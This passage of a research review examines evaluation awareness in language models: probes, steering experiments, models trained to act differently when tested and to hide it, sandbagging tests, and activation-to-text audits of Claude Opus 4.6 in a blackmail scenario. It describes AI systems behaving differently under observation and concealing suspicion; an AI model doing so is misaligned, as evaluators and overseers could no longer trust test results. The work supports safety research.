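They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to, for example, "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They used it to separate real chatbot requests from the prompts of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they do not believe. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

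The base versions of Olmo 3 already separated the two sets. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, improved the separation, and later training changed little. The directions after supervised fine-tuning and after each later stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but their similarity to the base version's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. This fits Nayan and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning helps models recognize test transcripts.

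It is less clear that the base models were recognizing tests. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK prompts and chatbot requests differ in topic, style and length. They argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs used to compute it match in all three. Matching does make the direction less likely to reflect these differences, but the prompts used to test it still differ in all three ways. A base model could separate the two sets by topic, for example, if it associates evaluators with questions of fact.

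Heidari and colleagues also checked whether models mention being tested when the probe indicates that they have noticed. They collected 3,000 responses per model to MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. The correlation between the probe's scores and the ratings never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

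The paper concludes that a model's internal representation does not necessarily predict what it says. That is plausible, but the models mention tests so rarely that the correlation would be low in any case. In the larger Qwen model, 5.3% of responses received a rating above zero. Even a probe that ranked all of these above all the others could reach a correlation of only about 0.39. In the Nemotron model, where 0.17% of responses did, the limit is about 0.07. The experiment shows that models seldom mention tests, but it gives much weaker evidence about how closely those mentions follow the representation.

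### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova set out to separate a prompt's purpose from its layout. She collected four groups of prompts: tests and real requests, each in a benchmark's layout and in free-form text.

The ordinary tests came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, benchmarks of general knowledge, science and math. The ordinary requests were the first messages in conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. She chose requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. To get real requests in a benchmark's layout, she had DeepSeek-V3 turn suitable ShareGPT messages into multiple-choice questions or word problems. To get tests in free-form text, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark about following conversations.

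She then trained linear probes on the final-token activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard probe learned only from ordinary tests and ordinary requests, as in most earlier work. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so it could not identify evaluations by layout alone. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Purpose | Layout | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
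|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Free-form | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use | Free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by layout. These figures come from one layer, but the probe's result for rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers that Devbunova reports. DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer when rewriting the prompts, which at first hid part of the effect. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluations.

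The probe responded to the requests' layout rather than their formality. When DeepSeek rewrote the requests in an impersonal, academic tone but left them in free-form text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. It classified 88 to 91% as evaluations when they had both an academic tone and a benchmark's layout, slightly fewer than when they had the layout alone.

The experiment rules out formality as the explanation, but it doesn't separate layout, the obvious remaining candidate, from the rest of the exam register. To turn a request for help into a question with four possible answers, DeepSeek had to change the request itself as well as its layout. Like an exam question, the result has no particular person asking and a single answer to find. Adding four lettered options below an otherwise unchanged message, like the casual one about the $1,200 debt, would test layout by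 itself.

A careful reader would probably call a rewritten request a test too, because few users type multiple-choice questions and nothing in the text shows that it began as a real request. The 94.5% is therefore not an error in the usual sense. It is still a problem for researchers who interpret the probe's output as awareness of being evaluated, because the probe responds to exam-like text whatever its purpose.

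### Whether paired training fixes the probe

Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as evidence that it learned the underlying difference between evaluation and deployment. However, she trained it on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so every source appeared in both sets. The probe could instead have learned which label went with each source.

The MuTual result makes this likely. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains no question, options or instruction, and Devbunova describes it as only an approximation of a conversational test. A reader who didn't know the benchmark would have little reason to call such a line a test, yet the paired probe classified every one as a test. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and the length matching did not cover them. The rewritten requests also have a recognizable source, since DeepSeek wrote all of them.

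A simple control would train a probe on an arbitrary grouping that matches neither purpose nor layout, with benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If this probe did just as well, the paired probe's accuracy would show only that the four sources are easy to tell apart. A better test of the remedy would use benchmarks and real requests from sources not used to train the probe.

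Nayan and colleagues came closer to such a test. They built directions from the yes-or-no questions about evaluation and applied them to Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Because the directions were not built from Devbunova's prompts, they could not reflect which label went with each source. This is modest evidence of a signal that doesn't depend entirely on layout, although picking the best of many layers would give a score somewhat above chance even without such a signal.

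When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify the same prompts, most did no better than guessing, and the best AUROC was 0.622. The AUROC of the Llama model that Devbunova had probed fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts. Much like the standard probe, the model identified over 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but almost never identified a rewritten request as real. Either the model has information that it doesn't use in its answers, or the paired probe's accuracy comes from recognizing where the prompts came from.

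Nayan and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because of an experiment in which they altered SAD prompts. One Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the changes disrupted the model's answers but not its internal distinction between tests and deployment.

But the changes in this comparison only added a fixed passage to every prompt. The original questions and requests remained, so the probe could still use the large differences in their wording. Two of the three passages also said that the model was being tested. With the first of these added, Gemma labeled far more real requests as tests, which lowered its accuracy but was reasonable given what the passage said.

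### Deception tests and harmful requests

Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as an evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with tests of deception. Their probe classified most of the prompts in three of the four sets as tests:

| Deception test | Share classified as tests |
|---|---|
| An automated trader reports to its boss after insider trading | 100% |
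| Multiple-choice questions that the model should pretend to find hard | 94% |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 81% |
| Short situations that reward lying | 37% |

The two results are compatible because the prompts are different. A harmful request in AdvBench or HarmBench is usually a direct instruction, with no lettered options or worked problem, so a probe that relies on layout will treat it like any other user's message. Most of the deception tests, by contrast, contain the structured text that Nguyen and colleagues' probe tends to classify as a test. The questions about hidden abilities, for instance, have lettered options and instructions for marking the final answer. The set with the lowest rate consists of short prompts that Nguyen and colleagues describe as closer to real situations.

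The 100% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. All 1,494 of those prompts are versions of a single story about a stock trader, so they are closer to one test than to many independent ones. The probe also gave more test-like scores to transcripts in which the model had behaved deceptively than to honest ones, so it may partly respond to deception itself.

The studies also used different models, probe-building methods and cutoffs. Running both probes on both kinds of prompt in one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Whatever the explanation, the paired probe's result on harmful requests raises doubt about what it learned. HarmBench is a test, so a probe that had learned a general concept of evaluation might be expected to flag at least some of its requests, unless they are so natural that the model cannot tell them from real ones.

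### Cues that larger models mention

Larger models might rely less on layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether prompts were tests and to explain their reasoning step by step. Another model sorted the explanations using categories from Needham and colleagues' study, including "invented details" (artificial-looking names and data) and "purpose" (reasoning about why someone would send the prompt).

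| Model | Invented details | Task format | Known benchmark | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary group the first two categories as structural cues, which made up at least 90% of explanations in models with under five billion parameters but only 60 to 66% in the two largest. They conclude that small models match patterns while larger ones begin to reason about the context.

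The separate columns show that mentions of format itself fell only from an average of 39% in the three smallest models to 31% in the two largest. Most of the overall decline was in mentions of invented details, which belong to a prompt's content. Almost half of what replaced them was recognition of a known benchmark, which is closer to memory than to reasoning about context. Reasoning about purpose increased but accounted for less than a fifth of explanations in every model.

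A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. This is a particular concern for the smallest models, since Nayan and colleagues found that models of this size can barely recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary therefore also estimated how much each token contributed to the answers of the two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The larger model drew on more of the prompt, but it may have been using many small cues rather than understanding the whole.

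They then tried two ways to stop the models from classifying prompts as tests. In the first, a language model edited the prompt, replacing test-like phrases and generic names with realistic ones while keeping the technical content. For example, a bare instruction to classify the sentiment of a customer review became a message from Alex in customer success about a diner at a restaurant. In the second, they steered the model away from "evaluation" at four layers, using a direction built from Nguyen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions.

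Singh and Chaudhary measured success by a "behavioral flip rate" on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests. On average, steering changed 27.0% of the answers from "test" to "deployment", editing changed 48.2%, and the two combined changed 70.6%. Steering changed more answers in the two largest models (39% and 41%) than in the others (15.5% to 25.5%).

The flip rate measures only how a model answers when asked whether a prompt is a test. A changed answer after an edit is often correct, because the new prompt does look more like ordinary use. Singh and Chaudhary report no control with random steering directions or ordinary rewording, so some of the answers might have changed anyway. Most importantly, they did not measure whether the models performed the tasks differently, so a model that now answers "deployment" may still classify the restaurant review as it did before.

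## Altering the evaluation signal inside the model

To find out whether the signal that probes read affects conduct, researchers have to change it and watch what the model does.

### What an intervention has to show

If a model complies with more harmful requests after researchers steer its activations away from "evaluation", it may have been refusing because it detected a test. But steering can also change behavior for other reasons.

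If recognition is the cause, steering the opposite way should have the opposite effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction that failed this check. It distinguished closed positions from open ones in betting scenarios, but steering a Gemma model forward and backward along it did not shift the model's wagers in opposite ways.

The effect also has to exceed that of random directions of the same length, which can themselves change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Any one random direction may have an unusually weak or strong effect, so a study should test many.

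Finally, the model has to keep working normally, because a model that can no longer follow a request may also stop refusing it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses the steering strength that changes the behavior most while keeping the loss of capability within set limits, and fixes that strength before the final test.

### A model trained to behave differently in tests

Nobody knows how an ordinary model's behavior should change when it recognizes a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to write type hints in Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a function takes and returns, so they are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a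 test, according to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

Hua and colleagues took their steering direction from the 16 pairs of prompts about users and evaluators that Heidari and colleagues later reused. Steering toward deployment reduced the type hints even when the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation. A general shift toward compliance or refusal would not obviously produce this change in behavior. But training had created the link between evaluation and type hints, so the result doesn't show that models form such links by themselves.

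Donnelly and colleagues compared steering with prompting in a similar model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol "§" to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to produce the symbol without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then either steered the model at six layers with the direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs or added a sentence about the situation to the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the symbol for three benchmarks and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

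| Condition | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told it is a test | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Steered toward a test | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Told it is not a test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Told it is deployed | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Steered toward deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

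Telling the model that it was not being tested almost eliminated the symbol everywhere, while steering toward deployment left it in most MMLU answers. But telling the model that it was deployed had less effect than steering. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so being told it is deployed doesn't contradict the signs of a test.

Prompting may have an unfair advantage here because the model had learned a rule about whether it was being evaluated, and "this is not an evaluation" answers that question directly. The prompt might not work on a model that had learned to disregard such statements, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model treating any statement as true.

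The direction that steered the symbol did not predict it. Just before the model began to reason, the direction's median AUROC across four datasets was 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best of ten probes reached 0.661. A direction can therefore control a behavior without being what normally triggers it.

### Harmful tool use in reasoning models

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three models that nobody had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. The models were QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen (a Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1). All three have about 32 billion parameters and reason in writing before they answer.

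The researchers wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed in whether the names and web addresses looked real or made up. An AI judge marked passages where a model's reasoning suggested that it was being tested. A linear probe separated these passages from ones about the task itself with 93 to 95% accuracy. Since many of the marked passages contain words like "testing", a classifier that counts words might have done about as well.

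Abdelnabi and Salem steered the models by editing their weights. They found the 800 rows of weights closest to the probe's direction, then added a multiple of that direction to each row or subtracted it. The edits strongly affected what the models wrote. QwQ's reasoning mentioned a test in 17.7% of responses to the paired requests before editing, 57.9% after editing toward awareness and 0.8% after editing away from it.

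To measure conduct, the researchers used 150 pairs of harmful tasks that involved a software tool. In one pair, the task was to forge a transcript from either "Stanford University" or "Test University". They counted a task as carried out if the model called the tool with some content. The table gives the percentage of tasks carried out.

| Model and type of name | Steered away from a test | No steering | Steered toward a test |
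|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ, made up | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3, real | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, made up | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen, made up | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out more harmful tasks when steered toward a test and fewer when steered away. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that these models may try to please an examiner or assume that a test has no real consequences. In Qwen3, steering away from a test roughly doubled the rate of carrying out harmful tasks that involved real names. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that awareness of being tested had made Qwen3 less likely to carry out these tasks.

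Qwen3's result may instead reflect damage to its tendency to refuse, because edits steering it away from suspecting a test could be up to five times as strong as edits steering it toward suspicion. If suspicion restrained the model, increasing it should have lowered the rate, but the rate rose slightly. The main results don't include steering in random directions, which could test whether the damage explains the result.

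The results also depend on how compliance is measured. Abdelnabi and Salem built the tool tasks after finding no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful requests from HarmBench or their own collection. They suspect, plausibly, that the AI judge missed partial compliance. The tool measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts any content as compliance. In one example, Qwen3 wrote a fake celebrity endorsement and added a note that it was fictional. Steering toward a test could produce more answers like this, in which case the count would overstate the harm.

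### Decodable, but hard to steer

Nayan and colleagues could decode the difference between tests and deployment in 35 open models. The best probe, in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, had an AUROC of 0.86. The median best layer was 46% of the way through the network, although the best layer is an unstable measure.

They then added a direction at one layer in a Gemma 2, a Qwen2 and a Qwen3 model, each with seven to nine billion parameters. This barely changed how well the models classified transcripts as test or deployment (AUROC changed by at most 0.017), but it might still have changed how they acted.

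Steering at three layers did more in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Nayan and colleagues report effects on three tasks and say that random directions reproduced none of them. On transcript classification, the detailed results support this for only one of the two steering directions:

| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.676 |
| Toward evaluation | 0.552 |
| Random direction, same strength | 0.685 |
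| Toward deployment | 0.601 |
| Random direction, opposite sign | 0.608 |

Steering toward deployment was hardly more effective than the random control. Both made the model worse at the task, so this half of the experiment provides little evidence of a specific evaluation signal.

The effect on harmful requests is more relevant to conduct. Across 200 HarmBench prompts, steering toward evaluation raised the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering toward deployment lowered it by the same amount. The random control, at the strength used to steer toward evaluation, lowered it by 2.5 points. Steering also slightly reduced accuracy on math and general knowledge, by 1.2 to 3 points.

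Steering toward evaluation made the model less safe, which is odd because telling models that a grader would assess the response had made them comply less. The steering direction may represent whether a request is hypothetical more than whether someone is grading the response. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when requests were hypothetical instead of real.

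The online post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* tests conduct more directly. Its author steered the same Llama model one layer at a time to see whether evaluation awareness causes sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The steering direction came from pairs of prompts with matching formats. The author decided in advance that steering would count as successful only if accuracy changed as predicted, by at least five points and by more than it did with 24 random directions.

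Steering at the main layer changed accuracy by only 1.8 points between the two extremes, not reliably more than steering in random directions did (p = .20). The 11.3-point change at a later layer could easily have been mistaken for an important effect without the random controls, but it was in the wrong direction and no larger than the change from random steering.

The author warns that the steering was weak and hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts. The model was also prompted to sandbag, so its sandbagging may not have depended on recognizing a test. The result might be different with stronger steering or with a model that sandbags without being prompted to.

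### Why the results differ

The models with type hints and symbols had learned a rule connecting evaluation to a specific behavior. An ordinary model may recognize a test without having such a rule, and then changing the signal should not change its behavior. The learned rule could explain why steering worked so well in the specially trained models, but it can't explain all the results, because Abdelnabi and Salem changed the behavior of models without this training.

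The number of layers altered may also matter, because after a change to one layer, later layers can still pick up signs of a test from other tokens and partly restore the signal. But we can't tell from Nayan and colleagues' comparison whether the improvement came from using more layers, because steering at several layers usually also increases the total push, and the comparison used different models. Heidari and colleagues got clear effects by steering single layers with pushes no longer than an average activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, this raised an AI judge's rating of test awareness in the output by as much as 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The larger Qwen3 model gave empty responses at some settings.

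Heidari and colleagues measured what the models wrote. Steering may change this more easily than what the models do, because it may only make evaluation a more prominent topic. Singh and Chaudhary's combination of editing and steering has a similar limitation.

Steering can change which kind of test a model mentions, and this may affect whether it complies with harmful requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* used Hua and colleagues' direction at four layers of Qwen3-32B. Among responses that mentioned being tested, steering toward evaluation raised the share that mentioned only a test of ability from 29% to 57%, and lowered the share that mentioned only a test of safety from 44% to 19%. Under this steering, the model complied with harmful requests in 71% of responses that treated the prompt as a test of ability, compared with 26% of those that treated it as a test of safety. The same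 steering could therefore make one model more compliant and another less so, depending on which kind of test each comes to treat the prompt as. The link between the kind of test and compliance is only a correlation, because steering also changed which responses mentioned a test at all.

The direction may also contain something other than evaluation, such as layout, as with the probes. When Nayan and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that separated tests from deployment in a small Gemma model, most of the features with the largest differences seemed to respond to formatting. Unrelated traits can also have similar effects. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features.

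In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent effect came from such an overlap. They found neurons in QwQ whose activity differed between sentences in its reasoning that mentioned a test and those that didn't, then held those neurons at their average level from the sentences that didn't mention a test. Holding 5,000 neurons at that level nearly eliminated remarks about tests.

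Refusals fell as well, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment but preserved the neurons' contribution along a known direction for refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. The loss of written remarks about being tested accounted for at most 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals, and the loss of unspoken awareness for at most 39 to 47%.

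About half of the effect on refusals therefore came from changing refusal directly. Without this control, all of it could have been attributed to evaluation awareness. Feng and colleagues' results also conflict with Abdelnabi and Salem's for the same model, QwQ. Suppressing the evaluation signal made it refuse less in Feng and colleagues' study but carry out fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's. The tasks and methods differed, but the conflict makes it hard to believe that both teams altered a single signal with a consistent effect on safety.

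### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The best comparison would be between a model and a copy of it trained to write type hints only during tests. Researchers would steer both with the same direction, at one layer and at several, keeping the total steering strength equal. They would use the same prompts throughout and record whether each version classifies a prompt as a test, mentions a test, writes type hints and carries out harmful requests. They would also need many random directions and a set of harmless tasks to detect general damage.

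If special training explains the strong results, steering should change type hints in the copy but not the original's behavior, even when it changes how the original classifies prompts. If the number of layers matters, steering at one layer should fail in the copy too, and spreading the same amount of steering over several layers should work. If steering changes both versions' remarks about tests but not how they handle harmful requests, the choice of which outcome to measure would explain much of the disagreement.

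To test what the direction contains, researchers could repeat the experiment with a new direction, built from pairs that match in format and with its component along the refusal direction removed. If steering with it still changed how the original model handled harmful requests, and steering the other way reversed the change, that would be much better evidence that the model's recognition of a test affects its behavior. If the effect disappeared, the earlier steering had probably been changing format or refusal.

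## Audits of frontier models for recognition of tests

In most of the steering experiments, researchers chose in advance which distinction to look for. Developers who audit a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before release often don't know what they will find. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a method that turns a model's activations into English text. Its researchers had already used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a possible test when its output didn't mention one.

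### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one model. The first is the model under study, which stays fixed. The second, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a few short snippets of text about them. The third, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the average squared error:

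loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the verbalizer's description, and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The symbol h̄ stands for the average of all the lists. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair had a loss of 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

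The loss does not require the description to be readable or even true. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They then penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

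That information may be mostly about the text the model has just read. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 64% of the variance. This suggests that a score between 0.6 and 0.8 could come largely from repeating or summarizing recent text, although a figure for Qwen3-8B isn't a baseline for Claude.

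The descriptions also contain invented details. For a couplet about a rabbit, one included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and test what they find by other methods.

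Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having an AI judge reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For instance, one described a text about a Korean language program as being about an "academic event" involving "language or cultural participation".

### An English question answered in Russian

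Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word did not appear to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian at earlier tokens and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model persistently represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was really Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

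Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages, which would have taught the model to look for traces of the original language in the English. They later found such examples in the training data. Inferring a prompt's original language would have improved the model's predictions on those examples, just as inferring the register does in pretraining.

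This is the most convincing of their case studies, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check and that could easily have been wrong. It is less clear that the model represented the user's native language and not just the language of its coming reply. The two languages match in the faulty examples, and counting mentions of "Russian" doesn't distinguish them. Retraining the model without those examples would also test more directly whether they caused the problem.

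Bazzani and Mossing found separate evidence that activations can contain a writer's native language. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Information about a user can therefore be present in a model's activations even when the model does not report it correctly, as with the stereotyped topics that probes detected but direct questions did not.

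### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

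To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, produced a description for each token, and had an AI grader look for references to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

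Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that its method found signs of test awareness in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude for coding, the grader flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

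Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these percentages are not the model's confidence that it is being tested. They also depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. At 0.1%, about 5% would. Descriptions within a transcript are not independent, so the true share of descriptions that mention a test may differ, but a 26% rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the responses showed suspicion throughout.

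The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. This may be partly because it sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an open remark about a test didn't mention a test.

One description that counted as aware for SWE-bench included the phrase "consistent with swebench task format", and one for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, included "GPQA-style question". A programmer helping a colleague with a well-known benchmark problem could recognize it in the same way without thinking that anyone was testing them. Some of the measured awareness is therefore recognition of a familiar source or format, which many probes for evaluation also detect.

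### Whether the measured state is a belief

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model toward and away from a direction that represents being tested. In all six evaluations they sampled, the measure rose when they steered toward that direction and fell when they steered away from it, including those in which the model never mentioned a test.

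This check is partly circular because the researchers added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. A verbalizer that only described the added direction would produce the same result, whether or not the model had come to represent its situation as a possible test.

The third check used realism edits, in which Claude rewrote the user prompts in 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use and left the system prompts unchanged. One chemistry question listed the measurements for "an unknown organic compound" and gave four lettered answers. In the new version, the user begins with "Hey", explains that they have just made the compound in the lab, and names the same four possibilities in a sentence. Measured awareness was equal or lower after the edits in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrite kept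 the chemistry but changed the register, layout and apparent purpose together, so the result doesn't show which of these changes affected the measure.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) accepts that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argues that none of the three checks shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded benchmark formatting or the artificiality of a prompt would respond to the same changes in the same way.

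They argue more broadly that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the right activations, but not that it correctly explains what those activations do. For example, a description might state that some activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that they represent the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations, so the second part could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

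Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted each claim to measure how much it contributed to reconstruction. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text. Šekrst and Geld note that nobody ran this test on claims about the model's own processing, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

They also point out that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow where it matters most. The researchers could search the training data to explain the replies in Russian, but no similar record shows whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. This is a fair criticism of treating the descriptions as a readout of the model's thoughts, as Anthropic's announcement does in its subtitle. It matters less when the measure is used to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues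 recommend. A test that produces many references to benchmarks probably has obvious artificial features, however the model interprets them.

Researchers could separate the effect of a problem's format from the model's belief that it is being tested by collecting benchmark problems that real users had pasted into a conversation for help. If the measure was just as high for these as for the benchmark itself, it would mostly reflect recognition of the problem.

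The verbalizer may also recognize a test when the model under study did not. It starts as a copy of that model and was trained on the same benchmarks. Activations that encode only a bug in a Django web application might be enough for it to guess "SWE-bench". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could infer more than the activations contain, although they think this less likely than with a direct question, because it receives only one token's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same problem, citing earlier evidence that such tools often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's.

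### From descriptions to causes

An auditor who finds that Claude suspected a test still has to determine whether the suspicion changed its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to answering a question like this in an experiment about rewards. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this might be an alignment test.

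The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model gave odd answers more often than when it was steered in a random direction, so information about the reward affected its answer. But the experiment changed only the described reward, not the suspicion of a test. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

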